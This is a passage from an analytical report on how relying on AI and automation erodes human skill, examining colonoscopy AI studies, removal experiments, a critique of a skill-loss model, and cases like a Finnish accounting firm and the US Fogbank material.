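The researchers didn't randomly choose which doctors would get the AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The patients, for example, were somewhat different. More were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the fall remained. They could not adjust fully for the reason for each examination, because it was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

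Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have missed more if they were hurrying to keep up. But the screening examinations had stopped, so their total workload may have grown much less than that. Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to show whether they were rushing, but the researchers had none.

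Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean. A centre that happens to have an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period to limit the influence of slower changes, but three months is too short to tell whether the loss would have deepened, levelled off or disappeared. The doctors are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in that time, especially as they were still doing nearly half of their examinations without the AI. The researchers guess that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the AI was on.

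The journal published several letters in response to the study. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to these letters, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions, and asked for proper trials. They also agreed that the loss might be larger for serrated lesions, growths that are harder to spot and that they had not counted.

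### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to such a trial came from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between them. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth) of at least 5 mm, rather than counting adenomas.

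| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may be temporary, since they were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work.

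This is only partly reassuring. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The confidence interval for their change also includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. The study ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a loss of skill that affected only those.

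In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Japanese centre that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. Pedersen's explanation does not fit this result well, because these doctors also used AI in only some examinations. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the finding but noted that it came from a single centre and that the study team included developers of the AI system.

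A February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that in the Japanese data, doctors had found larger adenomas more often without the AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the detection rate is no longer a reliable way to check whether colonoscopy is preventing cancer. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before the AI was introduced and 0.063 after), so patients may have lost less than the headline figure implies.

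A review of bowel cancer detection, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems right. The Polish study is a reason to measure doctors' unaided skill, but it is not strong evidence that AI generally reduces it.

### Experiments that remove the AI

Outside medicine, researchers can randomly give some people AI and then take it away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments that did this, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone, and skipped nearly twice as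 many.

The AI group in that experiment may have kept more people who were bad at fractions. The researchers excluded anyone who could not solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by asking it for the answers. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a test that everyone took without AI at the start. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping no longer was.

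How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The participants chose how to use it, though, so this comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. They received the same pay whether or not they got the answers right, so they had less reason to keep trying than a doctor does.

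An earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues gave similar results with GPT-4, a much older model. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, secondary school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed to tutor them reduced some of the harm.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study with logic puzzles in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker participants may have been more likely to ask. But whatever the reason for the difference, those who asked consistently performed better with the AI than they could alone, so anyone who had only their assisted scores would overestimate their unassisted skill.

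### Skill that decays and skill that never forms

The Polish doctors had their skill long before they used AI, but a trainee who learns with AI from the first day may never acquire it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers worked with a software library they didn't know. Those with access to AI showed less mastery of the library when tested, which reflects a failure to learn rather than a loss of existing skill.

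These experiments are too short to show lasting damage, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* itself states. It also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

The two kinds of loss need different tests. A hospital can detect decay by comparing a doctor's unaided work with that doctor's results from before the AI. A doctor who trained with AI has no such results, and may improve every year while remaining worse than a doctor who trained without it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors, for example, had about 17 months more practice after the AI than before it, and the study had no comparison group that could show whether they would have improved more or less without it.

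Suppose a centre has 20 doctors who each find adenomas in 28% of patients when working without AI. Every year two of them retire and are replaced by two doctors who trained with AI and find adenomas in only 18% of patients without it. The centre's average unaided rate falls to 23% after five years and 18% after ten, although no doctor has become worse. Monitoring individual doctors for decline would not detect this fall.

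Recovery time also differs. An experienced doctor who has become inattentive might need a few weeks of practice, but a doctor who never learned to search the bowel without AI needs the training they missed, and the colleagues who could provide it may have retired.

Evidence from ordinary practice can easily hide this problem. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at the others. This is good evidence that AI helps while it is available, but an editorial published with the study warned that AI might act as a crutch for trainees and conceal their lack of skill until the AI is removed.

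### A year in radiation oncology

Detection rates show a loss of skill only after it has happened. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied earlier changes in cancer specialists' habits. They spent a year at a North American hospital group that had introduced an AI system for planning radiation treatment. The system proposes how to aim the dose at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and staff can then adjust the plan. The 42 participants were doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the plans). The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched 52 sessions in which staff explained their thinking as they worked.

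In the early months, every official measure looked good, and planning was 15% faster. But some staff felt their instincts had dulled. One dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. The plans were still of acceptable quality, and one administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" Ehsan and colleagues call such changes in staff "asymptomatic" because the usual measures don't detect them.

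From about the sixth month, the staff's concerns became more specific. By the ninth, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the AI, and they managed it but took longer than they used to. A few people had started to practise on their own initiative, and one made at least one plan a week without the AI.

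Most of this evidence is self-reported. The researchers had not timed manual planning before the AI arrived and had no comparison group. They also changed the system partway through, adding a display of colleagues' earlier decisions to discourage staff from accepting the AI's plans too readily. The study is therefore more useful for showing where to look for skill loss than for measuring it. For example, a hospital could use its own records to count the plans staff drafted by hand. That count would have fallen months before anyone reported being slower. A fall would be a reason to test staff's skill, though it would not prove a decline, since drafting fewer plans by hand is sensible if the AI's plans are good.

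### What a verifier could have observed

A verifier given only the results of AI-assisted examinations at the Polish centres would have seen a detection rate of 25.3%, and could not have worked out from it that the unaided rate was 22.4%. To learn whether doctors' unaided skill had changed, the verifier would also need results from examinations done without the AI, both before and after it was introduced. The Polish centres had these results largely because they were taking part in a trial.

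Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work or simulations with the AI off. This would give the verifier the variable it is missing, but collecting enough data would take a long time. A hospital needs roughly 820 unaided examinations before the AI is introduced and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each Polish centre contributed about 66 examinations a month to the study before the AI arrived. At that rate, one centre would need about a year to collect the second set if it never used the AI, and about ten years if it switched the AI off for one patient in ten. A verifier that renews its guarantee every thirty days would have to decide many times before it had a clear answer. Detecting a decline in a single doctor is harder still, because with 100 examinations the margin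 of error is more than eight points either way.

Few people who work on AI safety are looking for this kind of harm. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling. Such a search will miss some papers, but probably not a whole field of research. They suggest that these harms are neglected partly because they are hard to identify early.

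Testing doctors without AI may also harm patients. If AI raises detection by four points, as in the American study, a centre that switches it off for 100 patients will find adenomas in about four fewer of them. The hospital that uses AI to read head scans could avoid this by testing its doctors on old scans whose right answers it already knows. But people often try harder when they know someone is testing them. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less able, they might have passed such a test and still missed adenomas on an ordinary day without the AI.

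## A mathematical model of skill loss under delegation

A hospital that tests its doctors without AI may wait a year or more for a clear result, so a verifier would need a way to estimate their skill in the meantime. In *The enrichment paradox*, a preprint, Park, Kim and Han (2026), three engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, propose two equations for how skill and delegation change together. They claim that skill collapses once AI passes a certain level of capability, and that nobody can realistically get that skill back. The equations are useful for thinking about the problem, but most of the numbers are poorly supported, and the second claim contradicts the equations.

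### Two equations

The model has two variables, each between 0 and 1. *H* is people's unaided skill at a task, where 1 is full competence. *D* is the share of the work they delegate to AI. The constant *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*.

Skill changes at the speed

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first term represents learning at rate α. People learn only from the share of work they still do themselves, 1 − *D*. They learn slowly near full competence, where little is left to learn, and near zero competence, because new skill builds on existing skill. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set to 0.01, represents what people can learn from scratch through education or training. The second term represents forgetting at rate β and grows with the share of work delegated.

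Delegation changes at the speed

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*.

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The second term represents social pressure, and δ sets its strength. *D̄* is the average share that people delegate, which equals *D* if everyone is alike. The factor *D*(1 − *D*) slows the change when people delegate almost nothing or almost everything.

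### Two stable states and a boundary

When *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable states, one where people have full skill and delegate nothing and one where they have no skill and delegate everything. People drift towards one or the other depending on which side of a boundary they start.

Park and colleagues use 0.05 for α, 0.03 for β and 0.5 for both γ and δ in their simulations. With these values and an AI of capability 0.9, delegation shrinks only if *H* is greater than 0.9 + *D*. In a hypothetical example, the doctors at two endoscopy centres all have a skill of 0.95. The first centre delegates 2% of its work. Its doctors' skill is above the threshold of 0.92, so delegation shrinks and they return to full skill. The second centre delegates 10%, so its doctors would need a skill above 1, the maximum, for delegation to shrink. Its delegation instead grows until it covers all the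 work, and the doctors eventually lose their skill entirely. At the start, however, the doctors at both centres are equally skilled, and skill at the second is falling by only 0.0007 per time step.

Crossing the boundary is therefore an event in the present, like the city's demand passing 80 MW, and a verifier that knew *H*, *D* and the rates could detect it long before any withdrawal. But it is a less settled fact than the number of doctors who can read a scan, because the second centre loses its skill only if its staff keep responding to AI as the second equation describes. A manager could stop the loss by fixing the share of work that staff may delegate.

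*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) reached a similar result with different equations. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people delegate more when the AI's work scores better than their own. They proved that this produces two stable states with a boundary between them, whereas a fixed share of delegation produces only one stable level of skill. A better AI moves the boundary so that more people end up with low skill, and it can also lengthen the period in which using AI seems beneficial. When they let people learn from the AI's output, which Park and colleagues' equations don't allow, people in the low-skill state kept some skill, but the state did not disappear.

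The agreement between the two models is weak evidence about real people, because both assume that practice builds skill, that delegation erodes it, and that people delegate more when AI outperforms them. Huang and Vishnoi present their model as a description of possible behaviour and did not calibrate it to real people.

### Forgetting rates from one number each

Park and colleagues took a forgetting rate from each of four fields:

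| Field | Loss | Period | Forgetting rate β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School exams | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Park and colleagues calculated these rates by leaving out the learning term and using β = −ln(1 − loss)/time. This formula gives a rate for any loss over any period, so the model was bound to fit. They admit that fitting a single data point leaves no degrees of freedom. They say the exercise is valuable because one structure works in all four fields, but almost any structure would work with only one data point per field.

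The colonoscopy rate, a β of 0.02, comes from the Polish study. It reproduces the 21% fall only if the doctors delegated everything for twelve weeks, but they used the AI in about 53% of the examinations that the study counted after the AI was introduced. With *D* at 0.53, skill would fall by 12% even if the doctors learned nothing from their unaided work. With the learning term included, and α at the value of 1 that Park and colleagues assign to these fits, skill would fall by only about 2%. Park and colleagues explain that their β already absorbs the share delegated, but the model then multiplies β by *D*, which counts that share twice.

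The other three rates have different problems. The 17% in Bastani and colleagues' school trial is a gap between two groups of students, so it may reflect a failure to learn rather than forgetting. Park and colleagues turned a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory into a decline of about 30% for navigation, but a correlation doesn't give the size of a decline.

For flying, they treated the 38% of pilots who failed basic tests of situational awareness as a 38% loss of skill. Tatel (2023) explains in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that pass rates can't measure a loss this way because they don't distinguish someone who barely passed from someone close to expert level. If every pilot slipped from just above the pass mark to just below it, all of them would fail although they had lost very little skill.

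Park and colleagues' main empirical test uses more data. They fitted the skill equation to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the international school assessment, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the equation accounted for about 95% of the variation. But they had no data on delegation, so they used each country's internet adoption, which doesn't distinguish a pupil who watches videos online from one who has a machine do their homework. The data also end in the year ChatGPT appeared, so they provide almost no evidence about AI.

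The comparison with simpler models is also doubtful. Park and colleagues used BIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and their model scored 521, while the better of the two simpler models scored 541. But their equation also needs a starting skill for each of the 15 countries, and their count of three parameters leaves these out. Including them would add a penalty of about 69, much larger than the lead of 20. Park and colleagues accept that the school data can't establish what caused the decline.

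### The threshold near 0.85

The claimed threshold comes from a simulation of 100 people, repeated with different levels of AI capability, *K*. Average skill ended above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues call 0.85 the critical threshold because the fall is steepest near it. Changing the other settings shifted the threshold within a range of about 0.82 to 0.92.

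The equations have no threshold at 0.85, since the skilled state remains stable until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues explain that random fluctuations push the simulated people over the boundary earlier. The outcome also depends on where people start. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their work, and from that starting point the equations lead to skill loss when *K* is 0.9, even without randomness. The centre that delegated 2% kept its skill with the same AI. A regulator therefore couldn't use 0.85 as a safe limit for AI capability without knowing how skilled people are and how much they already delegate.

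The threshold also depends on the share of tasks the AI can do ("scope"), which appears in neither equation. Park and colleagues say that readers should treat the threshold as a hypothesis.

To place real AI systems on the scale, they divided each system's score by that of human experts on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, and averaged the results. GPT-4 gets 0.86, which is above the threshold, but its bar exam result is disputed, and a less favourable estimate lowers its average to 0.83, which is below the threshold. The newest system they include, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, gets 0.96 and matches the experts on two of the tests.

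These tests are now too easy to be informative. Park and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so the scale can't distinguish a job in which AI equals the experts from one in which it far exceeds them. At a *K* of 1 the equations have no stable skilled state, so every such job would end in complete dependency. Exam scores probably overstate how well AI does real work, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, but that leaves *K* unknown for real work such as reading head scans in a particular hospital.

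### How much practice preserves skill

Park and colleagues also simulated rules that make people do some of their work without AI. With *K* at 0.9, the final skill was:

| Work done without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Under a 20% rule, or one day a week without AI, the simulated people still lost 62% of their skill, falling from about 0.8 to 0.305. Park and colleagues conclude that this rule preserves most of people's skill, but their figure of "92% more capability" compares 0.305 with the 0.159 that remains without a rule. Only the 40% rule kept skill above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient.

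AI outages had a similar effect, because they forced people to practise. Skill ended at 0.127 with perfectly reliable AI and at 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time. A hospital would do better to schedule the practice, since an unplanned outage may harm patients.

The first equation allows a simple check of the 20% rule. Suppose people practise for a fixed share of their work and delegate the rest. Ignoring ε, any skill survives in the long run only if the practised share is greater than β/(α + β). The answer therefore depends on how quickly people forget compared with how quickly they learn, and Park and colleagues use very different values in different parts of their work:

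| Source of the rates | α | β | Practice needed to keep any skill | Long-run skill with 20% practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy fit | 1.0 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.92 |
| Simulations | 0.05 | 0.03 | 37.5% | below 0.01 |
| School data | 0.013 | 0.004 | 24% | 0.04 |

The same rule can preserve nearly all of the skill or almost none of it. The simulations show less skill loss than the equations, partly because some simulated people delegate little and stay skilled. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, by contrast, any amount of practice preserves some skill, and 20% practice preserves 0.11 at their illustrative values.

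Experiments suggest that some practice is better than none. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a systematic review, found that people kept their resuscitation skills better after spaced training than after a single session, though many of the studies followed them only briefly. Tatel combined hundreds of studies of people who had stopped using a skill. Their accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month if they had no chance to perform the task, and by 0.02 if they had occasional chances. However, the second group had a larger initial loss, and performing the task occasionally made no clear difference to speed.

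Less than 20% may be enough for people who learned the task thoroughly. A review by the American research organisation MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which rehearsal helped people who had trained for a few days, but not those who had trained for ten. A hospital might therefore need to give its newest doctors much more practice than its most experienced ones.

### Lost skill grows back

Park and colleagues claim that even removing the AI completely cannot restore skill once it is close to zero, and that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their own equation shows otherwise. If *D* is 0, forgetting stops and only the learning term remains:

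d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*).

This is positive whenever skill is below 1, so skill always regrows. Starting from zero, the time it takes to reach a skill of *H* is

*t* = ln[(*H* + ε)/(ε(1 − *H*))]/[α(1 + ε)].

With α at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, people reach a skill of 0.5 after 92 time steps. Park and colleagues' supplement gives about 2,000, which is 1/(αε). Skill would reach 0.5 after 1,000 steps even if it kept growing at its initial speed, and in the model learning speeds up as skill grows. The main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which matches the equation for a rise from 0.01 to 0.5.

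Recovery in the model is no slower than loss. If people delegate everything, their skill takes 92 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, and without AI it takes 82 steps to return to 0.8. The recovery time isn't very sensitive to ε, because it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If ε were one in a million, people starting with no skill would reach 0.5 in 276 steps.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. While the AI remains available, people who have lost their skill have no reason to stop delegating, so the low-skill state can last indefinitely. Recovery after a withdrawal may still take far too long for the hospital's patients, who need someone to read their scans in the meantime. The 92 steps would take 21 months if each step is a week, and nearly eight years if each is a month.

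The equation may also overestimate how long experienced people take to recover a skill. In it, a doctor who has forgotten most of a skill learns at the same speed as a beginner with the same score. But according to Tatel, earlier research suggests that people who return to a skill start badly and then improve quickly.

### What older research found about forgetting

Psychologists have studied skill loss for over a century, mostly in people who stop using a skill altogether. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, estimates that people take about 6.5 months to lose half the accuracy they gained in training, and 13 months to lose half the speed.

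With complete delegation, Park and colleagues' rate of skill loss for colonoscopy would halve a doctor's skill in eight months, and their rate for flying would halve a pilot's in 29 years. The colonoscopy rate is therefore typical of people who have stopped doing a task altogether. The Polish doctors had not stopped, which is another reason to suspect that they had become less attentive.

*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* provides a small test of these rates. A year after training, the novices retained 76% of the speed they had gained (95% confidence interval 60% to 86%) and 68% of the reduction in errors (25% to 92%). After a year of complete disuse, the colonoscopy rate would leave 35% of a skill and the flying rate 98%, so neither matches the figure for speed.

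Researchers also disagree about the shape of the decline. In Park and colleagues' model, skill fades exponentially, losing a constant fraction of what remains in each period. Tatel found a linear decline, but nearly half of the gaps in practice he analysed lasted a week or less, so his result is weaker evidence about years of disuse. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 35 manuscripts, found a moderate loss overall but no clear linear relationship with time.

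The rate of skill loss also depends on the type of task. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) found that people lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed. It also cites early flight studies in which people retained continuous control better than fixed sequences such as preflight checks. Park and colleagues describe a similar pattern in later studies of pilots, who kept their manual skills but lost some of the thinking skills that automation had taken over. Reading a scan is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so doctors may lose this skill relatively quickly. But Arthur and colleagues and Tatel both found that people retain real-world tasks better than artificial laboratory ones.

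None of this gives a reliable rate of skill loss for experienced doctors. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of Arthur and colleagues' data. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, notes that most studies of health workers test novices or recent graduates. The results of these studies also vary widely. In one, anaesthetists retained 80% of their emergency airway skills, while in another, trainee surgeons completely lost their skill at a simulated shoulder procedure within six months.

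### What a usable model still needs

If the hospital's doctors delegated every scan for four years, they would keep 91% of their skill at the flying rate and 2% at the colonoscopy rate. A verifier could conclude very little from so wide a range, so the hospital would have to narrow it with its own measurements.

Huang and Vishnoi describe how a hospital could estimate the rates at which doctors learn and forget. The hospital would record the share of scans that doctors delegate, and regularly give them scans to read without AI, chosen at random so that doctors can't pick the easy ones. It would estimate the rates from changes in their results over time. Huang and Vishnoi have illustrated the method only with invented data.

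An average level of skill would also hide differences between doctors. A hospital with an average of 0.5 might have fifteen mediocre readers, or seven experts and eight doctors who can't read a scan at all. In the second case, the hospital could send its most urgent scans to the experts after a withdrawal.

Park and colleagues' equations leave out staff turnover. Their simulation replaces 2% of people at every step, but gives newcomers the average skill of those already there. When they gave all newcomers a skill of 0.5 instead, the results were similar but took longer to appear. Neither version covers a hospital whose remaining experts retire and whose new doctors have never read a scan alone.

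The equations also assume that everyone can relearn at once by doing the work, but a doctor learning to read scans needs someone to check the results. Suppose that each doctor who can read scans can train one colleague at a time, which takes eight months. If two of the fifteen doctors can still read scans, there will be four readers after eight months, eight after sixteen, and all fifteen after two years. If only one can, reaching fifteen will take two years and eight months. If none can, the hospital can't start until it finds a teacher elsewhere.

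## An accounting firm and a nuclear weapons material: knowledge that organisations lost

In 2015, a Finnish accounting firm replaced two older computer systems with a single new one. For years, one of the old systems had prepared part of the firm's clients' tax reports, which the new one couldn't do. The accountants had to do this work by hand again, and several found they didn't know how.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how the firm coped at first, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) gives a fuller account. The researchers were interviewing 13 people at the firm about automation in general when three experienced accountants unexpectedly said they were struggling. The researchers then spoke to the software's supplier and a professional association, and went back to the firm several times up to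 2020.

The study drew on 25 interviews with 16 people. Only four of them had lost skill themselves, and nobody had tested the accountants before the firm began using the software or after it stopped. The study therefore relies on what people remembered, although their accounts agreed with one another.

### A step that nobody knew about

The software dealt with depreciation, which spreads the cost of a building or machine over several years. In Finland, the amounts in a company's accounts can differ from those it reports for tax. Suppose a client buys a €100,000 machine and in the first year writes off €10,000 in its accounts but €25,000 for tax. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference, because unrecorded differences build up over the years until they are hard to trace.

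The software calculated both amounts, recorded the difference and filled in a form identical to the tax office's. Once it was gone, the accountants had to work in Excel and struggled to find the right figures. When the head of the unit asked one accountant where some numbers in an earlier tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software.

The most serious error was that nobody recorded the differences, because the accountants hadn't realised that the software did this or that anyone needed to. According to the 2018 paper, this went on for two years. Clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets didn't match, and the firm had to hire the software's supplier to trace the missing amounts.

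The accountants could have asked for this function while the firm was planning the new system, but they didn't know enough about the old software to say what they needed. One recalled that the planners had left out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that recorded the differences.

This was a dependency because the firm had done the work by hand before the software arrived. The work was slow and tedious, but the firm had the skills for it.

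### Why the firm noticed nothing

The firm's results showed no sign of trouble while the software was running. The tax office had often queried the firm's reports, but it came to do so rarely. When it did, an accountant could copy the answer the software had prepared. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed, so one accountant stopped paying attention in training sessions. The accountants could press a key to see an explanation of any calculation, but they seldom did.

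Managers had some idea of the risk. They appointed one "key user" to attend outside courses and teach the others, but didn't require anyone else to attend and never tested what the staff knew. The key user left soon after the firm dropped the software.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to two self-reinforcing loops. In the first, individual accountants can make a burdensome task easier by practising it, which takes a long time, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately. If the software never seems to fail, they stop tracking its steps, keeping up with the law and checking its results. As their skill fades, the task becomes harder to do by hand and the software becomes more attractive.

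In the second loop, the software saves time and improves the firm's performance, so managers see no reason to enforce training, and the staff practise even less. Park and colleagues' equations describe something like the first loop but leave out the second. At this firm, the managers who could have limited delegation had grown complacent for the same reason as the staff.

The researchers built this explanation from their interviews, using a known pattern from management theory. Practising accountants who reviewed it found it relevant to their work, but their review didn't test whether it is true. The explanation also includes no rates of skill loss, so a firm can't use it to predict how long its skills will last.

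Explanations may not keep people competent. The accountants rarely looked up the software's explanations, but the researchers think that knowing they could made them more willing to rely on the software.

### Two years of relearning

To recover, the accountants studied the tax rules, worked through example cases together and wrote manuals. The firm sent them on outside courses, and this time attendance was compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm removed the software, their skills were clearly improving. The researchers give no date for a full recovery.

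The firm also had help that other organisations might lack. The accountants could still open old client files in the software and work out how it had reached its figures, and the software's supplier was willing to sell them advice. If the supplier had gone bankrupt or refused to deal with them, two years might not have been enough.

### Fogbank

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a classified material used in its nuclear warheads. The government doesn't say what Fogbank is or does. No automated system was involved, but the existing warheads had a similar effect to the accounting software. As long as the warheads were in good condition, nobody needed to know how to make more Fogbank.

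In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76 submarine warhead. The programme required new Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, reports that the NNSA had kept few records of the process when it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

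The NNSA knew this was one of the programme's highest risks and had a sensible plan. It would open a new facility by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, it would experiment in the pilot plant and consider an alternative material.

The NNSA carried out little of this plan on time. The facility opened about a year late. It was the site's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, so the organisation was also out of practice at building one. The NNSA stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other programmes, and resumed it only in 2004. It dropped the alternative material because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had warned the NNSA against this assumption.

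In March 2007, the NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that successful production of Fogbank had begun that spring.

GAO puts the cost of the problems at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production and $23 million on the alternative material. The NNSA spent the other $24 million keeping the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills, while it waited for a material whose makers had retired.

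### The impurity

The Los Alamos laboratory published its own account in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret Nobody Can Say What It Is* reports that staff had to reconstruct the process from historical records because most of the original personnel were no longer available.

The best-known detail of the laboratory's account is that the original material depended on an impurity in its ingredients, and that its makers hadn't known this or needed to. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* sums up the lesson as "It's the impurity, stupid!" Since nobody knew the impurity mattered, the records could hardly have included an instruction to preserve it, and bringing all the makers out of retirement might not have helped either.

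The delay had other causes besides lost knowledge. GAO blames poor risk management, and points out that the new facility's late start matches the programme's delay almost exactly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks that bad planning mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. NukeWatch argues that production only needed to be given some priority, and that others used the Fogbank crisis to argue for designing new warheads. The Center and NukeWatch both campaign on nuclear weapons, but GAO's findings support their view of the delay.

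The one-year delay is a poor measure of what had been lost, though. Even if everything had gone to plan, about seven years would have passed between the decision to restart production and the end of the relearning period in 2007. Some of that time reflects a lack of urgency, but most of it was for building a plant and learning to use it. Better management could have prevented the delay, but that work would still have taken years.

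### Knowledge that outlives or outruns its experts

The hospital's doctors lose skill when they stop practising, but an organisation can lose knowledge even if nobody forgets anything, because much of that knowledge isn't in any one person's memory. Some is in routines, such as recording a tax difference every year, some is in records, and some is held by suppliers, such as the software company that followed changes in Finnish tax law. The rest survives only if experienced staff work alongside their successors long enough to teach them.

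Suppose ten people know how to make a material when production stops, and one retires every two years. After 20 years none of them still work there, although all ten may still remember everything. If training a successor takes two years, the organisation must start training by year 18. If it must first spend five years building a new plant, it must start building by year 13, when four of the ten are still at work.

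A manager in year 14 would see several experts on the staff and probably feel safe, but none of them would have time to finish training a successor. The deadline is already fixed, and a verifier could calculate it from the retirement dates, the training time and the building time.

### What stays behind when an AI system goes

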